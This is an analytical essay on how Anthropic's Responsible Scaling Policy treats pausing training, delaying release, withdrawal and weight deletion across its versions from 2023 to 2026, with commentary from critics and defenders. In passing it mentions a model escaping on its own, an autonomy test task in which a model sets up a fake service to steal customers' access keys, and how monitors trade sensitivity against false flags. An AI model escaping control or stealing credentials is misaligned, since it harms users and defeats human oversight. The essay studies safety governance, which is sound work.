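# What Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Says About Pausing, from 2023 to 2026

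## How the policy works and what "stopping" can mean

Anthropic is the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Its public Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it will deal with catastrophic risk from those models. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023, and by July 2026 Anthropic had amended or replaced the policy eight times. The policy is voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when it announced version 3.0. But the research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counts frameworks of this kind among the foundations of California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

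Version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) uses "catastrophic" to mean devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy does not cover misinformation or bias, which Anthropic addresses elsewhere.

In 2023, Anthropic said it would pause if a model became dangerous in this sense before the protections against it were ready. The versions of the policy between then and 2026 kept a commitment but changed its terms, and "pause" had more than one meaning in each of them. In 2026, the company gave up the commitment in its general form.

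### A conditional promise

The core of the policy has an if-then form: if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic will have certain protections in place. For example, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) covers the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model has this ability, Anthropic must guard the model against misuse and theft, to standards the document describes. Since 2024 Anthropic has called the dangerous level of ability a Capability Threshold, and that year it also introduced the name Required Safeguards for the protections.

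One advantage of this form is that nobody has to forecast when the ability will arrive. But protections can take far longer to prepare than the tests that show they are needed. In the 2024 text, Anthropic aimed to finish a full round of testing and decide what the results meant within about a month. In the 2023 text, it had already warned that the higher levels might require research breakthroughs, and guessed early on that security two levels above its current one would need several years of advance planning. The pause commitment covers the time between finding that a model has the ability and having the protections ready.

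The condition also doesn't require proof of danger. In 2023 Anthropic designed its tests to raise the alarm somewhat below the level that worried it. In 2024 it said it would instead treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that it might be unable to show this for a substantial period, even for a model that was not demonstrably close to the threshold.

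Anthropic grades its protections in AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In the 2023 text, ASL-1 is for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of danger, such as offering information about bioweapons that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. At ASL-3, access to the model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or the model shows a low-level ability to operate on its own. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model. The biosafety levels differ in that even the highest covers pathogens that already exist, whereas nobody had yet built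 the systems that the higher ASLs were supposed to describe.

The meaning of "ASL-3" has also changed. In 2023 Anthropic used it mainly for a set of protections but also, more loosely, for a model that needed them. From 2024 it reserved the term for protections. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic used the term only for the protections around existing models, because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models.

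### Having a model and using it

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, the model. Anthropic therefore separates the risks of merely possessing a model from the risks of using it. Possessing a model is risky because a thief may steal the weights and use them to help produce a weapon, or the model may escape on its own while staff are working with it. The risks of use include a customer or an employee getting harmful help from a model that is running as intended.

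Security safeguards protect the model's weights and include limits on who can access them, checks on the software the company runs, and monitoring for intruders. In 2024 Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to be working on the ASL-3 Security Standard. Deployment safeguards protect against misuse. Anthropic trains the model to refuse certain requests, runs automated filters on its inputs and outputs, and has experts try to get past these defences.

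Neither kind of protection can replace the other. In 2023 Anthropic judged that someone who stole a model's weights could almost certainly remove its trained refusals with a little more training, at less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. Refusals therefore offer very little protection after a theft. But even excellent security for the weights does not prevent a customer from misusing the model.

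The risk of theft begins during training, as soon as capable weights exist, while the risk from use begins only when somebody runs the model. Anthropic therefore made training and storage depend on the security safeguards, and use depend on the deployment safeguards. In the 2023 text, it promised to have security safeguards in place before training an ASL-3 model and deployment safeguards in place before deploying one. In the 2024 text, it said that training can continue if the company meets the ASL-3 Security Standard, even if it has not met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

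A Capability Threshold may call for one kind of protection without the other. For a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the 2024 text requires at least the ASL-3 Security Standard but sets no matching minimum for deployment. The concern in that case is much more about how fast AI development might go than about what a member of the public might ask the model.

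The line between training and use is not always clear. Anthropic counts its own staff as users, so a model can be in use long before anyone outside the company has seen it. Training also comes in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces answers or attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A model has to run to learn this way, so in the 2023 text Anthropic listed reinforcement learning among the internal uses of an ASL-3 model, and committed to log the inputs and outputs, keep them for at least 30 days and monitor them. It can matter a good deal whether a rule about "training" covers both stages or pretraining alone.

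Anthropic measures the scale of a training run by effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computation. If a developer doubles its computation and also finds methods that make each unit of computation go twice as far, its effective compute rises fourfold. In both the 2023 and 2024 texts, a fourfold increase triggers a new round of dangerous-capability tests. If the policy counted only computation, a developer could build a much more capable model on the same number of chips without triggering a new test. In 2024 Anthropic described how to track effective compute as an open research question, and kept the option of replacing the measure.

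### Five ways to stop

"Stopping" might refer to any of five acts, and each of them leaves something else running.

If Anthropic pauses a training run, the model stops becoming more capable, which limits how much damage a theft could do. But the weights from the run so far remain on the company's computers and can still be stolen. The pause makes theft harder only by giving the security team time to catch up.

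Stopping can also mean declining to start a larger training run while continuing to sell the current model. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause "scaling", which it defined as broadly increasing the capabilities of AI systems, whether through more computation or better algorithms. This covers more than a single run. Anthropic also committed to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with the existing tier of models in the meantime. The 2024 policy includes a milder option. If a model falls just short of a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, may limit the next increase in effective compute to less than the usual fourfold.

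Delaying a release is another kind of pause, since the training may already be complete. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Training may continue during a pause in general release, and staff and selected customers may still have access. Such a pause is also not evidence that the policy required one, because Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, whether or not the policy obliges it to.

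When Anthropic withdraws a model that is already in use, which it calls de-deployment, much of the burden falls on others, such as customers who have built products on the model and lose it at short notice. In 2023 Anthropic expected to need de-deployment only rarely. It could instead turn away new customers while still serving existing ones, which is a partial withdrawal at most. Even after a complete withdrawal, the model's weights still exist.

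Finally, Anthropic might lock away or delete the weights themselves. Locking them away reduces the number of people and machines that can reach them, and the company can reverse it later. Deletion is permanent if no copy survives, and Anthropic would have to train the model again to get it back. Deletion is the only one of the five acts that entirely removes the risk of possessing the model, but it also throws away what the company spent on the training run.

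The appropriate response depends on which safeguards are late. If Anthropic is missing only deployment safeguards, it can withhold or withdraw the model and continue training. If it is missing security safeguards, withholding the model achieves little, because a thief could steal the weights without a release. The natural options are then pausing training and taking some action on the weights. From 2024, Anthropic could also avoid the harsher options by adopting interim measures, which were faster or simpler substitutes that had to give the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards.

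### The versions, and who may change them

What Anthropic had to do on a given day depends on the version then in force. The changelog in version 3.4 gives these dates.

| Version | In force from | Short name | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | the 2023 text | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | the 2024 text | Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | the March 2025 text | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
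| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | the May 2025 text | Narrower list of insiders whom ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | the 2026 text | Comprehensive rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | the 2026 text, amended | Clearer AI research threshold; freedom to pause made explicit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | the 2026 text, amended | More oversight powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | the 2026 text, amended | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
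| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | the 2026 text, amended | Another change to the AI research threshold; new rules on reporting risk |

Anthropic's board of directors may amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also receives the company's risk assessments. The amendment rule doesn't give the Trust a veto. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, but it left amendments with the board. Since 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have proposed the amendments. Anthropic must also publish any changes. The 2023 and 2024 texts required it to do so before a change took effect, while version 3.4 says it may publish on the day the change takes effect.

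So Anthropic could also undo its own pause commitment, and it said early on what might lead it to loosen the rules. In 2023 it described an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and said it would loosen them only in consultation with governments. By 2024 the case it described was less extreme. If another AI developer passed, or was about to pass, a Capability Threshold without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own Required Safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own contribution, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

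## The 2023 text: pause first, then analyse

Near the start of the 2023 text, Anthropic stated its pause commitment in one general sentence: its commitment to follow the AI Safety Levels "implies" a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models that it could not yet protect as the corresponding level required. Later, it explained when it would test its models and what it would do if a test showed warning signs.

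### The general sentence

Anthropic directly promised to follow the safety levels, and wrote that this promise "implies" a commitment to pause. If the company may not train an ASL-3 model without ASL-3 security, and that security isn't ready, it has to wait. The pause was therefore only as demanding as the safeguards behind it. Anthropic had written down the safeguards for ASL-3 but only sketched those for ASL-4, so nobody could yet work out what would trigger or end an ASL-4 pause. If the board weakened a safeguard, it would also weaken the pause, even if the sentence about pausing stayed the same.

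Two pages later Anthropic repeated the promise without the word "implies", so that word should not be read as a loophole. It wrote, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" it has implemented. Containment Measures was its name at the time for security safeguards.

The "and/or" is ambiguous, but it most plausibly means that what Anthropic must do depends on which safeguards are missing, and that it must both pause training and delay release if both kinds are missing. Read alone, the general sentence could also let Anthropic keep training a dangerous model as long as it delayed the release. The direct commitment to pause training rules this out when the security safeguards are missing. When only the deployment safeguards are missing, delaying the release is enough.

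Later summaries dropped the ambiguity. At the start of the 2024 text, Anthropic described the 2023 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures. GovAI likewise describes the old policy as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Both are fair summaries of the whole document but firmer than the original sentence.

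The footnote on "scaling" causes a different problem, because Anthropic never said whether a pause would stop all scaling or only training. In the footnote, Anthropic counted better algorithms as scaling, so a pause in scaling ought to stop more than large training runs. But in the detailed procedure, it committed only to pausing "training". If the company halted a run while its researchers kept improving the training method, so that the run would produce a much stronger model once it resumed, it would be following the procedure but still scaling under the footnote's definition.

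Anthropic also described the commitment differently depending on the audience. In the launch announcement, the company wrote that the levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling got ahead of safety. That description doesn't mention delaying releases, although elsewhere in the announcement Anthropic promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model that showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse under expert testing. It also adds the word "temporarily", which assumes that the safeguards will eventually be developed.

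Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on its safety practices for the British government, calls the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the whole policy. It drops "implies" and calls the pause "our commitment", but keeps the "and/or" and the footnote. A few paragraphs later, it goes back to saying that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause. Anthropic presented the pause this prominently to a government that was considering how to regulate the company, so it had little reason to complain if people took the commitment at face value.

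### When the tests take place

A promise to pause before a model becomes dangerous does little unless someone tests the model in time. Anthropic committed to test its models at each fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. The three-month rule was needed because a model can improve without another large training run, for example when staff fine-tune it on particular tasks or connect it to better tools.

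A model could become dangerous between one test and the next, so Anthropic designed its tests to give early warning. It aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the point where a test would give a warning and the point where it thought the model would be dangerous. Anthropic removed this gap, the safety buffer, in the 2024 text.

To see how the numbers fit together, suppose that Anthropic tests a model trained with effective compute C, and that the model falls just short of the alarm point. The alarm point is then barely above C, and the danger point is at about 6C. The next test takes place at 4C. By then the model is well past the alarm point but still short of the danger point, by a factor of

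6C / 4C = 1.5.

This is the worst case. If the alarm point were at 2C, the danger point would be at 12C, and the test at 4C would still be a factor of 3 below it.

Anthropic wanted the remaining factor so that training could continue during the tests. This may not give the testers much time. If a run adds computation at a steady rate and reaches 4C on day 60, it will reach 6C on day 90, so the testers have 30 days. If the run goes twice as fast, they have 15. Anthropic warned that serious tests could take a very long time, since they would probably require extra training to bring out everything the model could do. It also suggested it might test after every twofold increase at higher levels. The same buffer would then leave a factor of at least 3.

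The factor of 1.5 also has to allow for errors. A half-trained model hasn't been through the later stages of training, so it may do worse on a test than its underlying ability warrants. Effective compute also includes better methods, so a fine-tuning improvement worth a factor of 1.5 would use up the whole allowance without any further computation.

The larger difficulty is knowing whether a test really goes off six times too early in effective compute. Anthropic said that this was its aim but did not show how it arrived at the figure. It published numbers only for the autonomy alarm. It gave five sample tasks, such as setting up a fake copy of its own service to steal customers' access keys, and intended each to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it set off the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks,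 meaning three of the five. Anthropic said it chose the 50 per cent mark to provide the buffer, but the document does not explain how passing three of five tasks corresponds to a factor of six in effective compute.

Anthropic's definition of an ASL-3 model uses the same 50 per cent mark. Taken literally, this means that a model that sets off the autonomy alarm is already an ASL-3 model, with no buffer between the alarm and the level. This matters in practice because Anthropic planned a much harsher response to a model that had already passed the next level than to one that was merely close. Anthropic may have thought the real danger lay further on, since it considered an ASL-3 model unlikely to survive by itself in the outside world.

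### After an alarm

An alarm did not automatically stop training. Under step 1 of the response procedure, if Anthropic had already implemented the security safeguards for the next level, it would make sure they were active and then continue training. The deployment safeguards did not have to be in place yet, except for the logging and monitoring it had promised for internal use.

Step 2 applied if the security safeguards were not ready. Anthropic would first pause training, then analyse how dangerous the model was. The order matters because test results are nearly always open to argument, and a company that analyses first can keep training for as long as the argument lasts. Under the 2023 text, training would be paused during that time, so Anthropic would lose training time if it was slow to reach a conclusion.

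Under step 2a, Anthropic could conclude from its analysis that the test was too cautious. To do so, it had to find that the test had been triggered with more than a sixfold buffer remaining, and confirm that the model neither posed the risks of the next level nor came close to posing them. It would then write new tests and update the policy before training resumed. The board had to approve any update, so even a false alarm would require a board decision and a public amendment.

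The procedure is fairly strict, but its weakness is that Anthropic would decide whether its own test was sound while an expensive training run stood idle. The procedure does not require an outside reviewer at this point or specify who inside the company makes the decision. Almost everyone involved would welcome the conclusion that the test was badly designed. That conclusion might also be correct, since the tests were new and Anthropic expected to revise them.

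If the analysis showed that the model was close to the next level of risk, step 2b applied. Anthropic could not resume training until it had defined the next level and put that level's security safeguards in place. In 2023 it had already defined ASL-3, so the main task after a first alarm would be to secure the weights so that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and states would find it expensive to do so. Its separate promise to define ASL-4 first, which it later dropped, also applied. Step 2b had no time limit, so the pause would last until the required safeguards were in place, even if that took years.

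Step 2c applied if the model had already passed the next level during training, which meant that the early warning had failed. Anthropic had to lock down access to the weights immediately. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then meet to decide whether the danger was great enough to justify deleting them. Anthropic set no standard for that decision, and the chief executive would have the most reason of all the executives to regret losing the model. Afterwards the company would investigate what had gone wrong and change the policy, for example by testing more often.

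Step 2d covered a model already in use that turned out to be more capable than the original tests had shown. Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks that amounted to a "safety emergency". If it found one, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. Anthropic did not promise to withdraw the model, and expected the buffer to make withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

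This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the buffer protects against a model that gains ability between two accurate tests. In step 2d the test was inaccurate, and nobody knows in advance by how much. If the testers underestimated the model by a factor of two, it is probably still below the danger point, but if the factor was ten, existing customers may have been using a dangerous model for months. Anthropic's review of existing uses is supposed to catch this, but the buffer gives no reason to expect the review to find those uses safe.

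Steps 1 to 2c cover training and weights, while other parts of the text cover the release of a finished model. Anthropic would not deploy an ASL-3 model until world-class experts had spent dozens of hours in each field of risk trying to get seriously dangerous help from it, and had failed. If customers could train the model further or download its weights, the experts would have to test those forms of access too, and Anthropic admitted that the model might then be unable to pass. The policy also made an exception for vetted users whose legitimate work, such as cancer research, depended on the dangerous knowledge, so some people outside the company could still use a model whose general release was delayed.

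### Paying for a pause, and loosening the rules

Anthropic's duty to manage its "plans and finances" addressed the problem that a company can promise to pause and then find it can't afford to. The company may owe money for computers it has already ordered, or have told investors to expect a new product by a certain date. The duty covered both a pause in training and a long delay between training a model and deploying it. A long delay can be more expensive than a pause, because the company has paid for the whole training run but can't yet sell the model.

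Partners would keep their existing models during a pause, so revenue from those models would continue and the commitment would cost less to keep. Continued supply was also a selling point. In the launch announcement, Anthropic assured customers that the policy would not disrupt its products, and compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before releasing a product.

Anthropic did not say how long a pause it should be able to survive financially, how much money it would hold in reserve, or who would check, so an outsider could not have shown that it was in breach of the financial duty. Staff and board members could still cite the duty when the company made its budgets, until Anthropic dropped it in the 2024 text. The 2023 text also included a related, more concrete commitment to document and test Anthropic's internal safety procedures, including the procedure for pausing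 training after a warning sign.

The emergency exception applied only if a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would be useful in stopping that actor. An ordinary competitor with lower standards would not have met these conditions. Anthropic also promised to consult governments, though this did not give them a veto, and to make its case for loosening the rules public as far as possible.

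A footnote also limited the grounds for ending a pause. Anthropic rated a model by how much risk it added to what was already available from sources such as textbooks and search engines. In principle, it could lower a model's rating if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. But it excluded other companies' language models from this comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". If a rival released an equally dangerous model, Anthropic's own model would keep its rating, and the company would have no new reason to end a pause.

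People at Anthropic have since described the original commitment more loosely. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise away key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That describes the 2024 text well but not the 2023 text, whose exception required a reckless bad actor and an imminent catastrophe. A LessWrong commenter also quoted an interview in which Karnofsky said that a promise to pause no matter what everyone else was doing "was never the intent", and another commenter replied with the 2023 footnote. Karnofsky may well be right about the intent, but the published 2023 text was stricter.

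### Was it a pause?

The 2023 text appeared during a wider argument about whether to stop AI development. Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had published an open letter to call for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On a podcast on 6 October, Amodei expressed some sympathy for people who wanted to stop, but said that stopping indefinitely or for a fixed period didn't make much sense to him.

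A week later, Evan Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) like Anthropic's were the best way to get a pause. Hubinger disclosed that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had been involved in drafting its policy. He reasoned that a pause, unlike a permanent stop, has to end, so anyone who wants one should have a condition for ending it in mind and can ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He also argued that such a policy is easier to obtain because it restricts future models rather than present ones, and companies and governments are more willing to give up gains they don't yet have.

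Hubinger did not expect voluntary policies to be enough. He hoped companies would first commit to stop scaling at certain levels of ability, and governments would then turn those commitments into law. Before anyone trained a model that might be able to take over from humans, researchers would have to understand such models well enough to show they were safe. If they couldn't, scaling would stop until they could.

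Some critics rejected the demand for a precise condition. One commenter wanted to resume only when scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build very capable systems without a large risk of extinction, and pointed out that nobody could yet turn this into a benchmark. Another thought it most important not to presume that a pause would be temporary. Anthropic had presumed this in its launch announcement. The objection to a precise condition has some force, because such a condition helps only if meeting it makes the model safe. If researchers don't know what would make a model safe, it may be more honest to set a vague condition.

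Other critics doubted that Anthropic would ever have to pause. They thought a well-funded company could work through the list of ASL-3 security measures and carry on. Defenders replied that a conditional pause was supposed to work this way, because being able to avoid stopping by preparing early gives a company a reason to prepare. The two sides largely agreed on what the policy required, but disagreed about how hard the requirements were to meet and whether "pause" is a misleading word for something a company can avoid by being ready.

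In the 2023 text, Anthropic called the requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, given in Britain on 1 November, said that several teams had needed to greatly increase their hiring to have "a reasonable chance" of finishing the ASL-3 measures in time. A chief executive has an interest in making his own policy sound demanding, but hiring on that scale is expensive, which suggests that Anthropic took the possibility of missing the deadline seriously.

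Traders in the prediction market *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments cause them to pause scaling* bet on whether the commitments would delay scaling or the development of more powerful systems by at least a month. Hubinger and the market's creator were to agree on the answer. The estimated probability of a delay was 35 per cent early on, 21 per cent in February 2025 and 11 per cent that October. This is weak evidence because the market was small and used play money, and because we would also expect a low estimate if the policy had worked as its defenders hoped and Anthropic had prepared in time.

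The case against the policy was stronger for the levels above ASL-3. A participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions". Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 in time, but not to make the requirements strict, so it could have met the deadline with an undemanding document. Anthropic argued that it would only learn what ASL-4 required by working with less capable models, and that rules written in 2023 would almost certainly not last. That is reasonable, but it means that in 2023 no definite pause commitment covered the models that worried the critics most.

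The most systematic criticism came from *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023), which compared these policies with practice in industries such as nuclear power. In those industries, a company or regulator first sets an acceptable probability for a given amount of harm, then shows that the plant stays below it. Anthropic had instead named some dangerous abilities and the safeguards for them. It described certain outcomes as "unlikely" without saying whether this meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. On this view, Anthropic could follow the whole procedure, resume training on schedule and still be taking an unacceptable risk.

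Campos also thought that the name "responsible scaling" ruled out the option of not scaling, and proposed "voluntary safety commitments" instead. He especially criticised what he called the "white knight clause", which allows a company to race ahead because it considers itself safer than its rivals. He argued that every company considers itself one of the good ones, so such a clause cancels the commitment. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version. Because the policy's emergency exception was so narrow, his criticism applies much better to the general framework that inspired the policy than to the 2023 text.

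A commenter on Campos's essay accepted that the existing policies were insufficient, but said the real disagreement was whether they would make good regulation easier or harder to get. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano (2023), who had helped develop the idea of such policies, said he thought Anthropic's version made a pause more likely if the company couldn't implement protective measures quickly enough. He also thought that voluntary policies could not replace regulation.

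At the summit, Amodei agreed on the last point and called such policies a "prototype" for regulation. He also restated the commitment in his own words, saying that if a system shows certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place. His version is simpler than the 2023 text and in one respect stricter, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of safeguard. Taken literally, it would require Anthropic to stop training more powerful models even if only the deployment safeguards were late.

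In early 2025, a commenter looking back on Hubinger's post suggested that its title was wrong for voluntary policies but might be roughly right for policies enforced by international regulation. Hubinger replied that his account had included government action from the beginning, which is true. But in 2023 no government was enforcing Anthropic's policy, and the company would trigger, interpret and end its conditional pause by itself.

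### The commitment after eight months

Anthropic restated the duty the following spring in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 20 May 2024. It committed "to pause training or deployment if necessary" so that it would train, store and deploy models with certain dangerous abilities only when it could apply the ASL-3 standard. It called these abilities "Red Line Capabilities", a forerunner of the later Capability Thresholds. This version dropped the word "implies" and added storage to training and deployment.

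Anthropic reported that it was testing new models when they reached four times the compute of the last model tested, including in the middle of training, and retesting its most capable model every three months. It also saw value in fixing in advance which test results would count as intolerable, because this made the standard harder to relax under production pressure, even if the thresholds were somewhat crude. The company would face the same pressure in step 2a, when it had to decide whether an alarm was too cautious.

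The sixfold buffer and the financial planning duty did not appear in the May post. Anthropic conceded that it could not guarantee that its tests revealed everything a model could do, and that there was no clear line between trying very hard to find an ability and training the model to have it. It wrote that parts of the original policy were ambiguous and that an updated version would follow soon.

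## The 2024 text: temporary substitutes before withdrawal

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic replaced the 2023 procedure of alarms and branching steps with a single section, 6.2, on what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. One part kept a pause in training. Under the other two, which cover existing models, Anthropic first looks for a temporary substitute for the missing safeguards, and withdraws or deletes the model only if it can't find one.

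### A duty to reach a result

In section 6.2, Anthropic promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the ASL-3 safeguards are in place. This commits Anthropic to a result but lets it choose how to get there, whereas in 2023 it had mostly promised specific actions, such as pausing training or locking down the weights.

Suppose Anthropic has been selling a model for six months. Under the 2024 text, six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better prompting is enough to require a new round of full testing. The testers can no longer show that the model is well short of the weapons threshold, so Anthropic must treat the model as having crossed it. The model now needs ASL-3 safeguards against both misuse and theft, but the filters on its answers will take another two months to finish. The duty in Section 6.2 applies during those two months. It also applies if Anthropic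 has finished building the safeguards but can't show that they meet the standard.

Anthropic did not say how many days "promptly" allows. It also dropped its 2023 rule against supplying a model whose capabilities it had underestimated to new customers, so in the example it could keep adding new customers while it worked out a substitute. It did not put a number on "acceptable" either. But it used the same word for the level of risk it intended the ASL-3 safeguards to achieve, so the natural reading is that the model should be no more dangerous during the two months than after them.

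### What counts as a substitute

Anthropic calls these substitutes interim measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve one if it is quicker or easier to put in place than the ASL-3 standard it stands in for, and gives "the same level of assurance". When the policy took effect, Dario Amodei was chief executive and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the Responsible Scaling Officer. The two officers must share their plan with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither body has to agree to it.

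Interim measures go through a lighter procedure than the ASL-3 safeguards themselves. Before Anthropic relies on the ASL-3 safeguards, it has to write a report arguing that they work and send its decision to the board and the Trust. In general it also asks staff and outside experts for comments, and it must approve the safeguards again at least once a year. For interim measures, it needs only the plan. Section 6.2 sets no deadline for giving the board the plan and no expiry date for the approval. Anthropic did promise to notify the US government whenever a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, so officials would learn of the problem, but not necessarily of the interim measures.

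In one of Anthropic's examples, it could block some of the model's responses to prevent misuse. A filter that can distinguish a student's question about vaccines from one whose answer would help someone build a weapon may take months to develop. A crude filter that refuses nearly everything about dangerous viruses is much quicker to build and may stop an attacker just as reliably, but it would also block many students' legitimate questions.

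Anthropic could also withdraw the new model for a single subject, such as biology, and have an older, less capable model answer those questions. This works only if the software identifies those questions correctly, because an attacker who disguises a biology question as something else will reach the stronger model.

Another option is to make automated monitoring more sensitive, which catches more misuse but also flags more harmless conversations. Suppose ten conversations in a million are dangerous, and the monitor flags eight of them along with 1,000 harmless ones. At a more sensitive setting, it might flag nine of them along with 20,000 harmless ones. Anthropic would then have to check about twenty times as many flags to catch one more dangerous conversation. If the monitor works only after the model has answered, the attacker already has the answer. Greater sensitivity therefore seems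 unlikely to provide ASL-3 assurance by itself.

These examples resemble early, blunt versions of safeguards Anthropic was building anyway. Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 deployment safeguards on its updates page, with four layers: controls on who gets which kind of access, filters that check questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways round the defences. If the filters were ready before the other layers, Anthropic could run them at a much stricter setting in the meantime.

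For security, the example is to store the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network that meets the ASL-3 standard. According to the plan on the updates page, Anthropic intended to allow only approved software on every employee's computer, keep an inventory of all the software used in development, and regularly sweep its premises for intruders. Doing this across a whole company takes a long time, but a small network has fewer users and programs to control, so it might meet the same standard sooner.

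Anthropic did not say what the network's single purpose would be. If it is storage, nobody can use the model while its weights are there, so moving them means withdrawing the model. If it is running the model for customers, the network must handle a lot of outside traffic and may extend into a partner's data centres, which makes it harder to isolate. A gap in security could therefore force a withdrawal, even though Anthropic listed withdrawal only as a remedy for missing deployment safeguards.

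### How strict is "the same level of assurance"?

Read literally, the test is so strict that it's not obvious when a substitute would be both necessary and allowed. In 2023 the ASL-3 safeguards included many particular measures, so a rule that allowed a different measure of equal strength would clearly have made sense. But in 2024 Anthropic replaced many of these with goals. For example, it must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to be able to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. A crude filter that achieved this would already meet that part of the standard without an exception, and one that didn't would presumably fail the test for interim measures too.

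The most charitable answer is that the full standard requires more than meeting its goals. Anthropic also has to map the likely threats, set up a process for reviewing performance, and document how the model will be protected on partners' systems. A substitute might do without some of this for a few weeks. But "assurance" means justified confidence, and much of that confidence comes from the testing and documentation, so a substitute that skips them may protect the model equally well without providing the same assurance.

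Anthropic was more careful about a similar exception elsewhere in the document. If it gives vetted users a version of a model with fewer safeguards, it must "demonstrate" that other controls, such as access restrictions and monitoring, provide equivalent assurance. The rule on interim measures does not explicitly require a demonstration.

According to a footnote, Anthropic will choose, among the substitutes that satisfy the safety criteria, those that "minimize changes to customer experience". Safety comes first, and if two substitutes are equally safe, it makes sense to choose the one that customers prefer. But suppose that one filter only just gives ASL-3 assurance, while another gives it with plenty to spare but refuses more harmless questions. Read literally, the footnote requires Anthropic to choose the first filter. The extra margin would be worth having, because nobody can measure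 assurance precisely. Anthropic could have kept the choice open by writing that it "may" prefer the less disruptive option.

The footnote also affects how long a substitute is likely to stay in place. A substitute that irritates customers gives the company a commercial reason to finish the proper safeguards, but that reason disappears if customers hardly notice the substitute.

### Withdrawal and deletion

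The 2024 policy commits Anthropic to stronger restrictions in the "unlikely event" that interim measures can't adequately reduce the risk. If the deployment safeguards are missing, Anthropic will withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one that falls below the Capability Threshold, but may restore the original once it can meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. If the security safeguards are missing, Anthropic will delete the weights.

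The 2024 text is firmer on both points than the 2023 text, in which Anthropic promised neither withdrawal nor deletion. Its test for substitutes, equal assurance, is also stricter than the "minimum additional safeguards" of 2023. The 2024 text is therefore stricter, at least on what Anthropic must do when everything else has failed.

But Anthropic has to delete the weights only if every other measure fails, and it's hard to see how that could happen. It could copy the weights to an encrypted disk, wipe every other copy, and lock the disk in a guarded vault. This would be useless for business, but it is plausibly at least as safe against theft as the isolated network in Anthropic's own example. A company that can do this always has an interim measure available, so it would never have to delete the weights.

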